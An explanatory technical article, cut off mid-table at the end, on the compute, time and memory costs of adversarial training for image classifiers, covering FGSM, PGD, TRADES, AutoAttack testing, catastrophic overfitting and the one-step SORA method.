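# The computational cost of adversarial training: time, memory and what heavier defences add

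## What adversarial training does and what it consumes

Adversarial training is a method of training neural networks to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. At every training step, an algorithm searches for the change to each example that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered examples. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested over 50 published models and found that the most robust defences were mostly variants of adversarial training.

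Searching for adversarial examples requires running the network several extra times at every training step. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a model handled correctly until someone altered it slightly to cause an error. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make.

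A photograph of a ship in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, is stored as 3,072 brightness values (1,024 pixels times three colour channels), each a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A person still sees a ship, but an ordinarily trained network will very likely label the image as something else. For ImageNet, a much larger image collection, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey of the field's early years, cites error rates of around 63 to 69% under a simple attack with budgets from 2 to 32 levels.

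Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect of such small changes to the largely linear behaviour of networks. Consider a single unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts all n values by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε times n times the average weight size. For the ship, that is 8/255 × 3,072, or about 96 times the average weight size. Switching 96 of the values from black to white would move the sum by about as much, but the attacker's change is spread too thinly for anyone to see. Larger images have more values to shift, which makes the problem worse.

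The best-known demonstration used an even smaller budget. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda by the equivalent of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and the GoogLeNet network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number measuring how wrong the network's output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as a minimum over a maximum:

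$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and S for the set of perturbations within budget. The inner maximization is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small on average. If the attack always found the true maximum, a tiny loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the network on the training examples.

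Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. The method is practical because these peaks turn out to be of similar height. Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. One short search from one random start is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the true maximum. If the peaks varied wildly in height, every training step would need a much longer search. Mądry and colleagues also saw no benefit in restarting the search several times per batch, since the same image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

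Once the attack has finished, the outer half of training uses the perturbed image as a fixed example and updates the weights in the usual way, without differentiating through the attack's steps. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

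### FGSM, PGD and TRADES

The cheapest inner attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Earlier work had already tried training on adversarial examples, but it found them with an expensive optimisation procedure that was impractical to run inside a training loop. FGSM replaced that procedure with a single step:

1. Run the network forward on the image x and compute the loss against the correct label.
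2. Run it backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value, meaning how fast the loss rises when that value rises.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient, and move each input value by the full ε in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has left the valid range (below 0 or above 255).

In symbols, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, put the computation at one forward and one backward pass per example. The gradient describes the loss only at the starting point, so if the loss curves on the way to the edge of the budget, a full-size step can land on an input that doesn't fool the model. Relying on such one-step attacks risks *catastrophic overfitting*, a sudden collapse of robustness during training.

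Projected gradient descent with K steps (PGD-K) takes smaller steps and re-measures the gradient after each one:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the image.
2. Run forward and backward to get the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move each input value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back: pull any value that is now more than ε from the original image to the edge of the allowed range, and clip to valid brightness.
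5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are done, then train on the final point.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two levels each, with a budget of eight. Suppose the red value of 120 starts at a random 125 and the gradient stays positive. The first step moves it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection returns to 128, where it stays. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps. Whoever runs the training chooses the number of steps, K, which largely determines how much computation is needed. Below, "standard adversarial training" means training on the output of a PGD attack with several steps, like these.

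TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean image. The penalty measures the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed images, and has an adjustable weight of 1/λ. The inner attack therefore searches for the perturbation that maximises this difference, without using the label.

### Forward passes, backward passes and stored activations

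All these algorithms consist of the same two operations, so it is worth seeing what each one involves.

A network is a stack of layers. In a forward pass, the image enters the first layer. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per class.

A backward pass starts from the loss and works down. At each layer it arrives with a gradient g, which describes how the loss depends on that layer's output. Take a plain layer with weights W and input a, whose output is Wa. The backward pass can compute two products there:

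- Wᵀg, the gradient with respect to the layer's input. The layer below needs this to continue the calculation.
- gaᵀ, the gradient with respect to the layer's weights. The optimiser needs this to update them.

Each product takes roughly as much arithmetic as the layer's forward computation. An ordinary training step therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass. This makes the forward pass a convenient unit for measuring computation.

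An attack step needs only the gradient with respect to the image, so it can skip the weight gradients. A weight update computes the weight gradients and usually stops at the first layer, because the image doesn't need updating. Extending that backward pass by one layer also produces the image gradient, with almost no extra computation. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a one-step training method, uses this.

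The formula gaᵀ also explains what takes up the memory. It uses a, the layer's input activation from the forward pass, so the machine must store a until the backward pass reaches that layer. The backward pass reaches the bottom layer last, so the earliest activations are stored the longest, and nearly all the activations are in memory by the end of the forward pass. Nonlinear functions also require storage, since their gradients depend on the values that passed through them.

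In a convolutional network, the activations (the layers' outputs) usually take up far more memory than the weights. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, outputs 65,536 numbers per image if it has 64 channels and the image is 32 by 32. At four bytes per number, a batch of 128 images needs about 34 megabytes for that one layer's output. With 3-by-3 filters and 64 input channels, the layer's weights take up about 0.15 megabytes. Activation memory grows with depth, image size and batch size.

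### Four things to pay for

Arithmetic is the easiest requirement to estimate, because anyone can count the forward and backward passes from a description of the algorithm, and the count is the same on every machine.

Wall-clock time, the time people wait for training to finish, depends only loosely on the amount of arithmetic. The steps of a PGD attack have to run one after another because each starts where the last one ended. More processors can divide up the images in a batch, but they can't run these steps in parallel. A training time in hours also means little without details of the set-up. Teymourian and colleagues give enough detail to make theirs usable: a named network, 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and an Nvidia RTX 4090.

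Peak memory is the most accelerator memory in use at any one moment. A job that needs even slightly more memory than the card has will crash, and the user must then shrink the batch, buy a bigger card or recompute activations instead of storing them. More computation does not always raise the peak. A PGD attack can discard each step's activations before the next step begins, so a longer attack takes more time but leaves the peak about the same. A method that has to keep several networks' activations at once cannot limit its peak this way.

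Of the computation adversarial training requires, papers most often leave out the repeated runs used for tuning. Teymourian and colleagues complain that many supposedly fast methods hide a large amount of tuning, because they need new settings for each dataset and architecture to stay stable. To show how the weight 1/λ in TRADES affects the result on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tried ten values at 100 epochs each. That is at least ten complete adversarial training runs, and presumably more, since each result comes with a spread. A method that trains in half the time but needs five trial runs to find its settings uses more compute in total than a slower method that needs no tuning.

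### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack at a named budget, and it depends heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of eight levels, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the real one.

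A poorly chosen attack can make a model look far more robust than it is. A 2019 model by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% accuracy under a 100-step attack on the usual cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under Croce and Hein's full set of attacks. The model's class scores were so large that the probability of the correct class rounded to 1 and the gradient rounded to zero, so the first attack had no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant made that attack work again without changing any of the model's decisions.

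Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take this kind of choice away from the people proposing a defence. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a different loss, which rescaling the scores cannot disable, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
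- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Testing such an image takes up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further queries, compared with 20 iterations in a PGD-20 test.

AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the drop was larger than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Mądry and colleagues' model lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and several defences that had been reported as better scored lower than it under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the "minimal test" for a new defence, and Teymourian and colleagues were still reporting AutoAttack results in 2026. Robustness claims based only on a short PGD attack deserve some suspicion.

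Any comparison should include both clean and robust accuracy, because a method can trade one for the other. When Zhang and colleagues raised the TRADES weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on a mid-sized network, robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. The number of attack steps stayed the same, so the gain in robustness required no extra computation.

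Whether a more elaborate defence is worthwhile depends on how much compute it needs on the network at hand and what standard adversarial training could achieve with the same amount. Standard adversarial training could make good use of extra compute through more attack steps, a proper search over settings, or a bigger network. Mądry and colleagues found that widening the network kept lowering the adversarial loss, while their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, gave every image the same label.

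## Estimating the cost of standard adversarial training

The compute needed for adversarial training can be estimated in advance from just the number of attack steps and a count of forward and backward passes. The estimate is 15 to 25% too high for the best-documented timings below, which is close enough for a budget.

### Counting the passes in one training step

Take one batch of images and PGD-10 with the usual cross-entropy loss. The unit is the arithmetic of one forward pass on that batch.

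1. An attack step costs 2 units: 1 for the forward pass and about 1 for a backward pass that skips the weight gradients.
2. Ten attack steps cost 20 units.
3. The weight update on the finished adversarial examples is an ordinary training step, which costs 3 units.

The total is 23 units, or about 7.7 times the 3 units of ordinary training. For K attack steps, the total is 2K + 3 units, which is 1 + 2K/3 times the compute of ordinary training. Each extra attack step adds two thirds of the compute of ordinary training.

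The count excludes taking signs, projecting and clipping. These operations act on 3,072 values per CIFAR-10 image, while a forward pass of ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, takes about 0.56 billion multiplications for the same image.

TRADES costs slightly more. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran PyTorch's operation counter on their PGD-10 training loop and got 27 units, nine times ordinary training. They break it down like this:

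- 20 units for the ten attack steps;
- 1 unit for a forward pass on the clean images, because the attack needs the clean outputs to compare against;
- 2 units for two more forward passes, one clean and one perturbed, to compute the training loss;
- 4 units for the backward pass, which is twice the normal size because the loss depends on the outputs for two sets of images.

The loop runs the clean images forward twice, so one of the 27 units is avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that a more efficient implementation could reuse the first result.

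TRADES adds 4 units of computation regardless of the number of attack steps. This increases the total by 17% with ten steps, but would increase it by 80% with one.

### The K + 1 rule

A common textbook rule is that PGD-K training takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. The attack requires K pairs of forward and backward passes, the weight update requires one more, and the rule assumes that every pair takes the same amount of computation. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, similarly describe the overhead as one forward and one backward pass per attack step.

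For PGD-10, the K + 1 rule gives 11 times the computation of an ordinary training step, or 33 units. This is 10 units more than the count of 23 because the rule includes a set of weight gradients for each of the ten attack steps, which the attack doesn't use. The software can skip these gradients if the programmer freezes the weights during the attack. If the code instead runs a full backward pass at every attack step, it computes them and throws them away, and the K + 1 rule is correct. This mistake in the code is easy to miss because the trained model comes out the same.

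| Attack steps (K) | Cross-entropy, (2K + 3)/3 | TRADES, (2K + 7)/3 | K + 1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 7 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 11 |
| 20 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 21 |
| 40 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 41 |

For long attacks, K + 1 overshoots the cross-entropy count by nearly half. The table also shows why published multiples vary so much, and a multiple is of little use without its K. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) cites a multiple of up to thirty times ordinary training, which would mean 29 attack steps with wasteful code or about 44 with efficient code.

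### Measured training times

Gupta and colleagues timed ordinary training and PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10, running both for 155 epochs on two Nvidia V100 GPUs. Training time for ResNet-50 rose from 1.1 hours to 6.8, a factor of 6.2. For WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual number of channels, it rose from 2.2 hours to 14.7, a factor of 6.7. Both factors are a little below the predicted 7.7 and well below 11.

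Subtracting the ordinary run from the adversarial one and dividing by the ten attack steps shows that each step added 52% of an ordinary run for ResNet-50 and 57% for WideResNet-28-10. The pass count predicts 67% and the K + 1 rule predicts 100%. The measured figures are closer to the first prediction, so the code for these runs very probably skipped the weight gradients during the attack steps.

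The remaining gap probably comes from work that happens once per training step however long the attack is, such as loading images and applying the weight update. If this work took 15 to 22% of ordinary training time, it would explain the whole difference. That share is a guess, but a plausible one. Rounding also affects the gap, since "1.1 hours" could be anything from 1.05 to 1.15.

An older pair of timings is harder to interpret because it is quoted without the number of attack steps. Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card of the time. Ordinary training took 56 minutes and adversarial training took 460, a factor of 8.2. That factor fits either about eleven steps by the pass count or about seven by the K + 1 rule. Xiao and Zheng ran the baseline defences from the original papers'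 code, and Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10. If this run also used seven, the code may have computed weight gradients unnecessarily. If it used ten, the pass count is only slightly too low.

For planning, 1 + 2K/3 is a sensible central estimate and K + 1 a sensible upper limit.

### Why memory doesn't grow with the number of steps

A ten-step attack takes ten times as long as a one-step attack but needs about the same amount of memory, because each step reuses the memory that held the previous step's activations. Only the original images and their current perturbed versions have to be kept between steps. For a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, at four bytes per value, each set takes about 1.6 megabytes.

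Memory use is highest during the weight update, which ordinary training also performs. PGD-1 and PGD-40 should therefore have about the same peak memory use as ordinary training.

TRADES raises peak memory, though not in proportion to K. Its backward pass needs the activations for both the clean and the perturbed images, so activation memory roughly doubles.

These estimates depend on treating the finished adversarial example as a fixed input. If the weight update also required backpropagating through the attack, training would have to store the activations from all K attack steps at once, and memory would grow with K, as time does.

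Storing extra copies of the weights adds little memory by comparison. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) introduced WOT, which saves several snapshots of how the weights changed during training and learns how much of each change to keep. With PreActResNet-18, standard adversarial training used 4,213 MB and WOT used 4,635 MB, an increase of 10%. The network's roughly 11 million weights take up about 45 MB, so the extra 422 MB could hold nine full copies. For VGG, an older convolutional network, memory rose from 3,409 MB to 3,771 MB, also about 10%.

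To explain why the increase is so small, the WOT paper cites a 2016 study by Rhu and colleagues. Activations and the gradients flowing back through them took up 81% of memory in AlexNet, an early image network, and 96% in VGG-16. The share for activations alone would be somewhat lower. The WOT measurements compare two adversarial methods, so they don't directly test the effect of K. The argument that memory stays constant as K changes is based on how the algorithm works.

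### Attack steps, examples and epochs

Kaufmann and colleagues factor the running time of adversarial training into three parts: gradient computations per example, number of examples and number of epochs. With the pass count filled in, the total is

$$\text{single-image forward passes} = (2K + 3) \times \text{examples} \times \text{epochs}$$

PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 155 epochs takes the equivalent of about 178 million forward passes, compared with 23 million for ordinary training. Halving the examples or the epochs halves the total. Halving the attack steps saves slightly less, because the weight update still takes 3 units. Researchers have tried reducing each of these three factors, with very different effects on robustness.

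#### Fewer attack steps: friendly adversarial training

The most drastic way to cut attack steps is to use only one, which carries the risk of catastrophic overfitting. A gentler way is to stop the attack on each image when it has done its job. Early in training the network is easy to fool, and one or two steps may be enough to change its decision. *Friendly adversarial training*, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, works as follows:

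1. Before each attack step, check whether the network already misclassifies the perturbed image.
2. If it does, take up to τ (tau) further steps and then stop. Useful values of τ range from 0 to 3.
3. If it doesn't, keep going, up to the usual maximum of K steps.

The check uses the forward pass that the next attack step needs anyway, so it adds computation only once, when the attack stops. If images need four steps on average instead of ten, the attack takes 8 units, the last check 1 and the weight update 3, for a total of 12 units instead of 23.

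Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured the saving by the average number of backward passes per image in each epoch. This number rises during training because the network gets harder to fool, and it jumps slightly whenever the learning rate drops. The saving therefore shrinks as training goes on.

To save time with fewer passes, the code also has to remove finished images from the batch as it goes. A GPU processes a batch together, so if one image out of 128 needs all ten steps, a simple implementation runs ten steps for the whole batch.

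The friendly version was originally meant to improve clean accuracy. A full-length attack can push an image far into another class's region, and training on many such images makes the classes harder to separate. On WideResNet-32-10, the friendly version reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for standard adversarial training. It therefore appears to improve both measures with less computation.

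Friendly adversarial training did less well in a later test with AutoAttack. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* reports that a PreActResNet-18 trained this way had 86.9% clean accuracy but only 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. With standard adversarial training, clean accuracy was 81.3% and AutoAttack accuracy 48.0% at the best checkpoint, compared with 84.4% and 42.5% at the end of training. Shortening the attack seems to improve clean accuracy and speed but reduce robustness somewhat.

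#### Fewer examples: data pruning

Kaufmann and colleagues trained on the full dataset for the first few epochs and then permanently removed part of it. They used a one-step attack, so their absolute times are far below those of PGD training, but removing examples should save a similar fraction of the time with any attack. Their CIFAR-10 results with random removal are averages over 30 models:

| Images removed | Training time | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
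|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 minutes | 79.7% | 44.6% |
| 20% | 25.6 minutes | 73.3% | 39.6% |
| 60% | 16.0 minutes | 64.0% | 33.5% |

The time saved doesn't justify the lost accuracy. Saving 15% of the training time lowers robust accuracy by five points, and saving 47% lowers it by eleven. Selecting images by their loss didn't help either. When Kaufmann and colleagues removed the 60% of images with the highest and lowest losses, AutoAttack accuracy fell to 25.3%.

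The result was better on MNIST, where removing 60% of the images, chosen by their loss, cut training time by about a third and left AutoAttack accuracy at 70.1%. The reported improvement of 0.06 percentage points is better described as no measurable change, because the standard deviation between models was more than seven points.

Handwritten digits are probably repetitive enough that a network can learn from fewer of them, but on CIFAR-10, training data is the last thing to cut. Bartoldson and colleagues used an enormous amount of compute to train their best model on 300 million synthetic images, and it reached a robust accuracy of about 74% under AutoAttack.

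#### Fewer adversarial epochs: delaying the attack

Running the attack in the early epochs may waste computation. Gupta and colleagues tested a fully trained robust network on adversarial examples made with its own earlier versions. The network classified examples from the early epochs almost as accurately as clean images. The examples only began to fool it once the weights had settled near their final values, with the sharpest change at the first drop in the learning rate.

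Their method, *delayed adversarial training*, therefore starts with ordinary training and switches the attack on later, when the training loss flattens. The loss counts as flat once the latest epoch's loss is within a set percentage of the average over the preceding epochs. The switch has to come before the first drop in the learning rate. When Gupta and colleagues switched later than that, the network could no longer adapt properly, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. For the same reason, adding a short period of adversarial training to a fully trained ordinary network doesn't work.

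For WideResNet-28-10, the delay cut training from 14.7 hours to 7.8. Going by the two per-epoch times, the switch must have come at around epoch 86 of 155. Clean accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.9%, and robust accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 48.5% to 49.7%. For ResNet-50, the delay cut training time by 46% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points, while robustness barely changed.

These results call for some caution because the robustness tests used PGD with up to 100 steps, not AutoAttack, and the settings that trigger the switch needed tuning. The delay also saves less when the schedule is already short. With about half as many epochs, it saved 28% instead of 47%.

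The last epochs are also worth cutting. Gupta and colleagues stopped standard adversarial training soon after the first learning-rate drop, which reduced training time from 14.7 hours to 10.9 and slightly raised robust accuracy, to 49.2%. This is consistent with the fall from 48.0% to 42.5% in the PreActResNet-18 experiments, since late in training the network can overfit to the adversarial examples it trains on and become less robust. Combining the delay with early stopping took 4.1 hours, little more than a quarter of the original time, and gave 53.6% under PGD-10, the best result of the four variants. When compute is limited, this combination is worth trying before removing data.

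### A worked estimate

Suppose someone wants to train a robust WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with two V100s, for 155 epochs, and expects to need five runs to find good settings. They only need to measure the ordinary training time, which is 2.2 hours.

| Item | Calculation | Hours on two V100s |
|---|---|---|
| One run, PGD-10 with cross-entropy | 2.2 × 23/3 | 16.9 |
| One run, PGD-10 with TRADES | 2.2 × 27/3 | 19.8 |
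| One run, PGD-10 from epoch 86 | 86 ordinary epochs, 69 adversarial | 8.7 |
| One AutoAttack test | 44 million forward passes | 4.2 |
| Five cross-entropy runs and one test | 5 × 16.9 + 4.2 | 88.7 |
| Five delayed runs and one test | 5 × 8.7 + 4.2 | 47.7 |

The full and delayed runs took 14.7 and 7.8 hours, so the estimates are 12 to 15% too high. It is better to overestimate when booking machines.

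Testing with AutoAttack takes a surprising amount of compute. An image that survives all four attacks can take 8,800 forward passes, counting each gradient iteration as 2 and each query as 1. If about half of the 10,000 test images survive, those images alone take 44 million passes, nearly twice as many as the ordinary training run. It makes sense to tune with a short PGD attack and save AutoAttack for the final model.

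Activations take up most of the memory in this estimate. The network has 24 main convolutional layers in three groups of eight. Each layer's output contains 163,840 numbers per image in the first group, 81,920 in the second and 40,960 in the third. If the software stores two arrays of this size per layer, one for the convolution and one for the adjacent normalisation step, the total is about 18 MB per image, or 2.3 GB for a batch of 128. The weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages add about 0.4 GB. TRADES doubles the memory for activations to 4.7 GB.

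These figures are a minimum. The same count for PreActResNet-18 gives about 0.7 GB, but the measured figure above was 4.2 GB, presumably because the GPU libraries reserve a lot of working space. Since pass counts give fairly reliable estimates of time but activation counts don't reliably predict memory, the practical solution is to run a few ordinary training batches on the actual card, note the peak memory and the time per batch, and multiply only the time by 7.7.

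## Cutting the cost with one-step attacks, and how that fails

The most direct way to reduce the compute adversarial training needs is to attack with one step instead of ten, which is called *single-step adversarial training*. Each training step then takes 5 units (2 for the attack and 3 for the weight update), about 1.7 times the compute of ordinary training, compared with 7.7 times for PGD-10. Any defence that uses more compute than single-step training has to beat both it and PGD.

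The simplest form of one-step training, which uses FGSM examples, fails badly. When Teymourian and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 83.8% of clean images but 0.00% of images attacked with AutoAttack. Most research on one-step training tries to prevent this failure while keeping the time savings.

### Free training, random starts and extra noise

Shafahi and colleagues proposed *free adversarial training* in 2019. It takes the weight gradients and the image gradient from a single backward pass:

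1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images, and run the network forward and backward once.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradients.
3. Move the perturbation with the image gradient from the same pass.
4. Replay the same batch until it has had m passes, then use the final perturbation as the starting point for the next batch.

A replay takes 3 units, like an ordinary training step, and each one updates the weights, so the attack itself adds almost no computation. But replaying each batch m times makes every epoch m times as long. Teymourian and colleagues used eight replays and only ten epochs, for a total of 240 units per batch, compared with 150 for thirty epochs of FGSM training. On CIFAR-10, free training reached 77.5% clean accuracy and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

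*FGSM with random start*, which Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced in 2020, did slightly better on both counts with less compute. It adds random noise of up to 8 levels to each input value, takes one FGSM step of 10 levels from there, and clips the total change to 8 levels. Suppose the red value is again 120 and its gradient is positive. If the noise moves it to 125, the step takes it to 135 and clipping returns it to 128. If the noise moves it to 114, it ends at 124. The changes therefore vary in size and average about 6.9 levels instead of 8.

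*N-FGSM*, a 2022 method by de Jorge and colleagues, adds noise of up to 16 levels, takes a step of 8 and does not clip the result to the budget. The same red value can end anywhere from 112 to 144. A defender can train on images outside the budget because the budget limits only the attacker.

Both methods still take 5 units. With PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, random start reached 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM reached 44.0%, compared with 46.2% for PGD-10. With the larger WideResNet-28, N-FGSM reached 45.3%, but random start fell to 0.00%, like plain FGSM.

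### Catastrophic overfitting in a training log

This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. The network's robustness to multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero, often within one epoch, while it remains robust to the one-step attack used in training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds. To look at it more closely, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch:

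| Measurement | Last healthy weights | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD-10 attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

This collapse would look like progress in an ordinary training log, since clean accuracy goes up and the training loss hardly changes. Short PGD attacks are also misleading, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse.

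In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 using FGSM with random start at twice the usual budget. The final model had 80.8% clean accuracy and 76.6% accuracy under FGSM, but 0.00% under PGD-10. The best checkpoint from the same run had 54.7%, 34.3% and 26.0%, respectively. Choosing between them by clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would therefore select the model that fails completely against PGD-10.

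The practical safeguard is to run PGD-10 on a small held-out set after every epoch. For 1,000 images, this takes 21,000 forward passes, about 8% of an epoch of one-step training on CIFAR-10. Keeping the best checkpoint saves a usable model if training collapses, but the epochs after the collapse are wasted.

### Why training doesn't correct itself

Teymourian and colleagues blame the fixed size of the perturbation. If every training example sits 8 levels away from the clean image, the network can lower its loss at that distance without lowering it for the images in between. They call this *epsilon overfitting*. Their collapsed FGSM model had 91.3% accuracy under a one-step attack of 5 levels, but only 38.2% under a weaker one of 3 levels. PGD can find the vulnerable spots in between, and at 3 levels it reduced the model's accuracy to 0.19%.

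When the loss surface is curved, a full-size step can even produce an image with a lower loss than the clean one, and training on such images distorts the surface further.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the input. The attack computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal the label. A network that learns this signal can classify the training examples without becoming robust. To test the idea, they added a term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. With this term, training with random start no longer collapsed and finished at 34.0% under PGD-10. This result fits the backdoor explanation, but it is also consistent with epsilon overfitting, because the term may help simply by making the perturbations more varied.

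Pan attributes the collapse to a change in the weights that barely affects the training loss, so gradient descent does little to reverse it. In Pan's experiment, a running average of the weights, which lags behind the latest ones, kept 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Pan measured the network at points between this average and the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77%.

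This suggests a fix that needs little compute, which is to reset the weights to their running average whenever held-out PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than a set amount. Resets don't fix plain FGSM, because its running average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combined them with a stronger training loss that needs three forward passes per step. This method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without resets but in none of four runs with them, and those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

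### SORA: choosing the step size from two gradients

SORA, the one-step method of Teymourian and colleagues, tries to prevent the collapse by shortening the attack step when the loss surface bends. It gets the information it needs from two image gradients:

- g, the gradient at the random starting point, which the attack needs anyway;
- g′, the gradient at the finished adversarial example, which comes almost free with the weight update.

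The attack moves in the direction p = sign(g). At the start of the step, the slope of the loss in this direction is p·g, which equals the sum of the absolute values in g, written ‖g‖₁. At the end it is p·g′. The ratio

$$r = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\lVert g \rVert_1}$$

therefore measures how much the slope changed along the way. If r is 1, the loss rose in a straight line. If it is 0, the step ended at the top of a hill, and if it is negative, the step went past the top.

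Suppose the loss follows a parabola along this line. The slope of a parabola changes at a constant rate, so after a step of size α the peak must be at distance

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - r}$$

from the start. If the slope has halved, for example, the peak is twice as far away as the step just taken. Measuring curvature normally requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Comparing two first derivatives gives an estimate along the one direction that matters here.

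SORA uses a rougher version of the formula. It replaces the α on top with a constant of 0.02, about 5 levels, averages r over recent batches and caps the result at 16 levels. With these settings, the maximum step is 16 levels when the average is above about 0.68, 10 levels when it is 0.5 and 5 levels when it is 0. A full training step looks like this:

1. Add random noise of up to 8 levels to the images and compute g.
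2. For each input value, draw a random step size between 0 and the current maximum, and move the value that far in the direction of p.
3. Clip to valid brightness, but not to the budget.
4. Update the weights on the result and keep g′.
5. Update the average of r and the maximum step for the next batch.

The step size for each batch therefore comes from earlier batches, with different images and slightly older weights. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by saying that the collapse affects all images at once. Pan found a more gradual collapse, in which about 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image, starting with those classified by the narrowest lead over another class. This probably does little harm to SORA, because a running average can still respond to a gradual change.

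Removing parts of the method shows that the adaptive step size matters most. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes, SORA reached 45.6% accuracy under PGD-10. Accuracy fell to 17.2% without the adaptive maximum, but only to 45.4% without the random draw in step 2. Random variation in step size, meant to counter epsilon overfitting, seems to contribute little once the step size adapts.

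Teymourian and colleagues compare costs by counting passes per batch:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Memory grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
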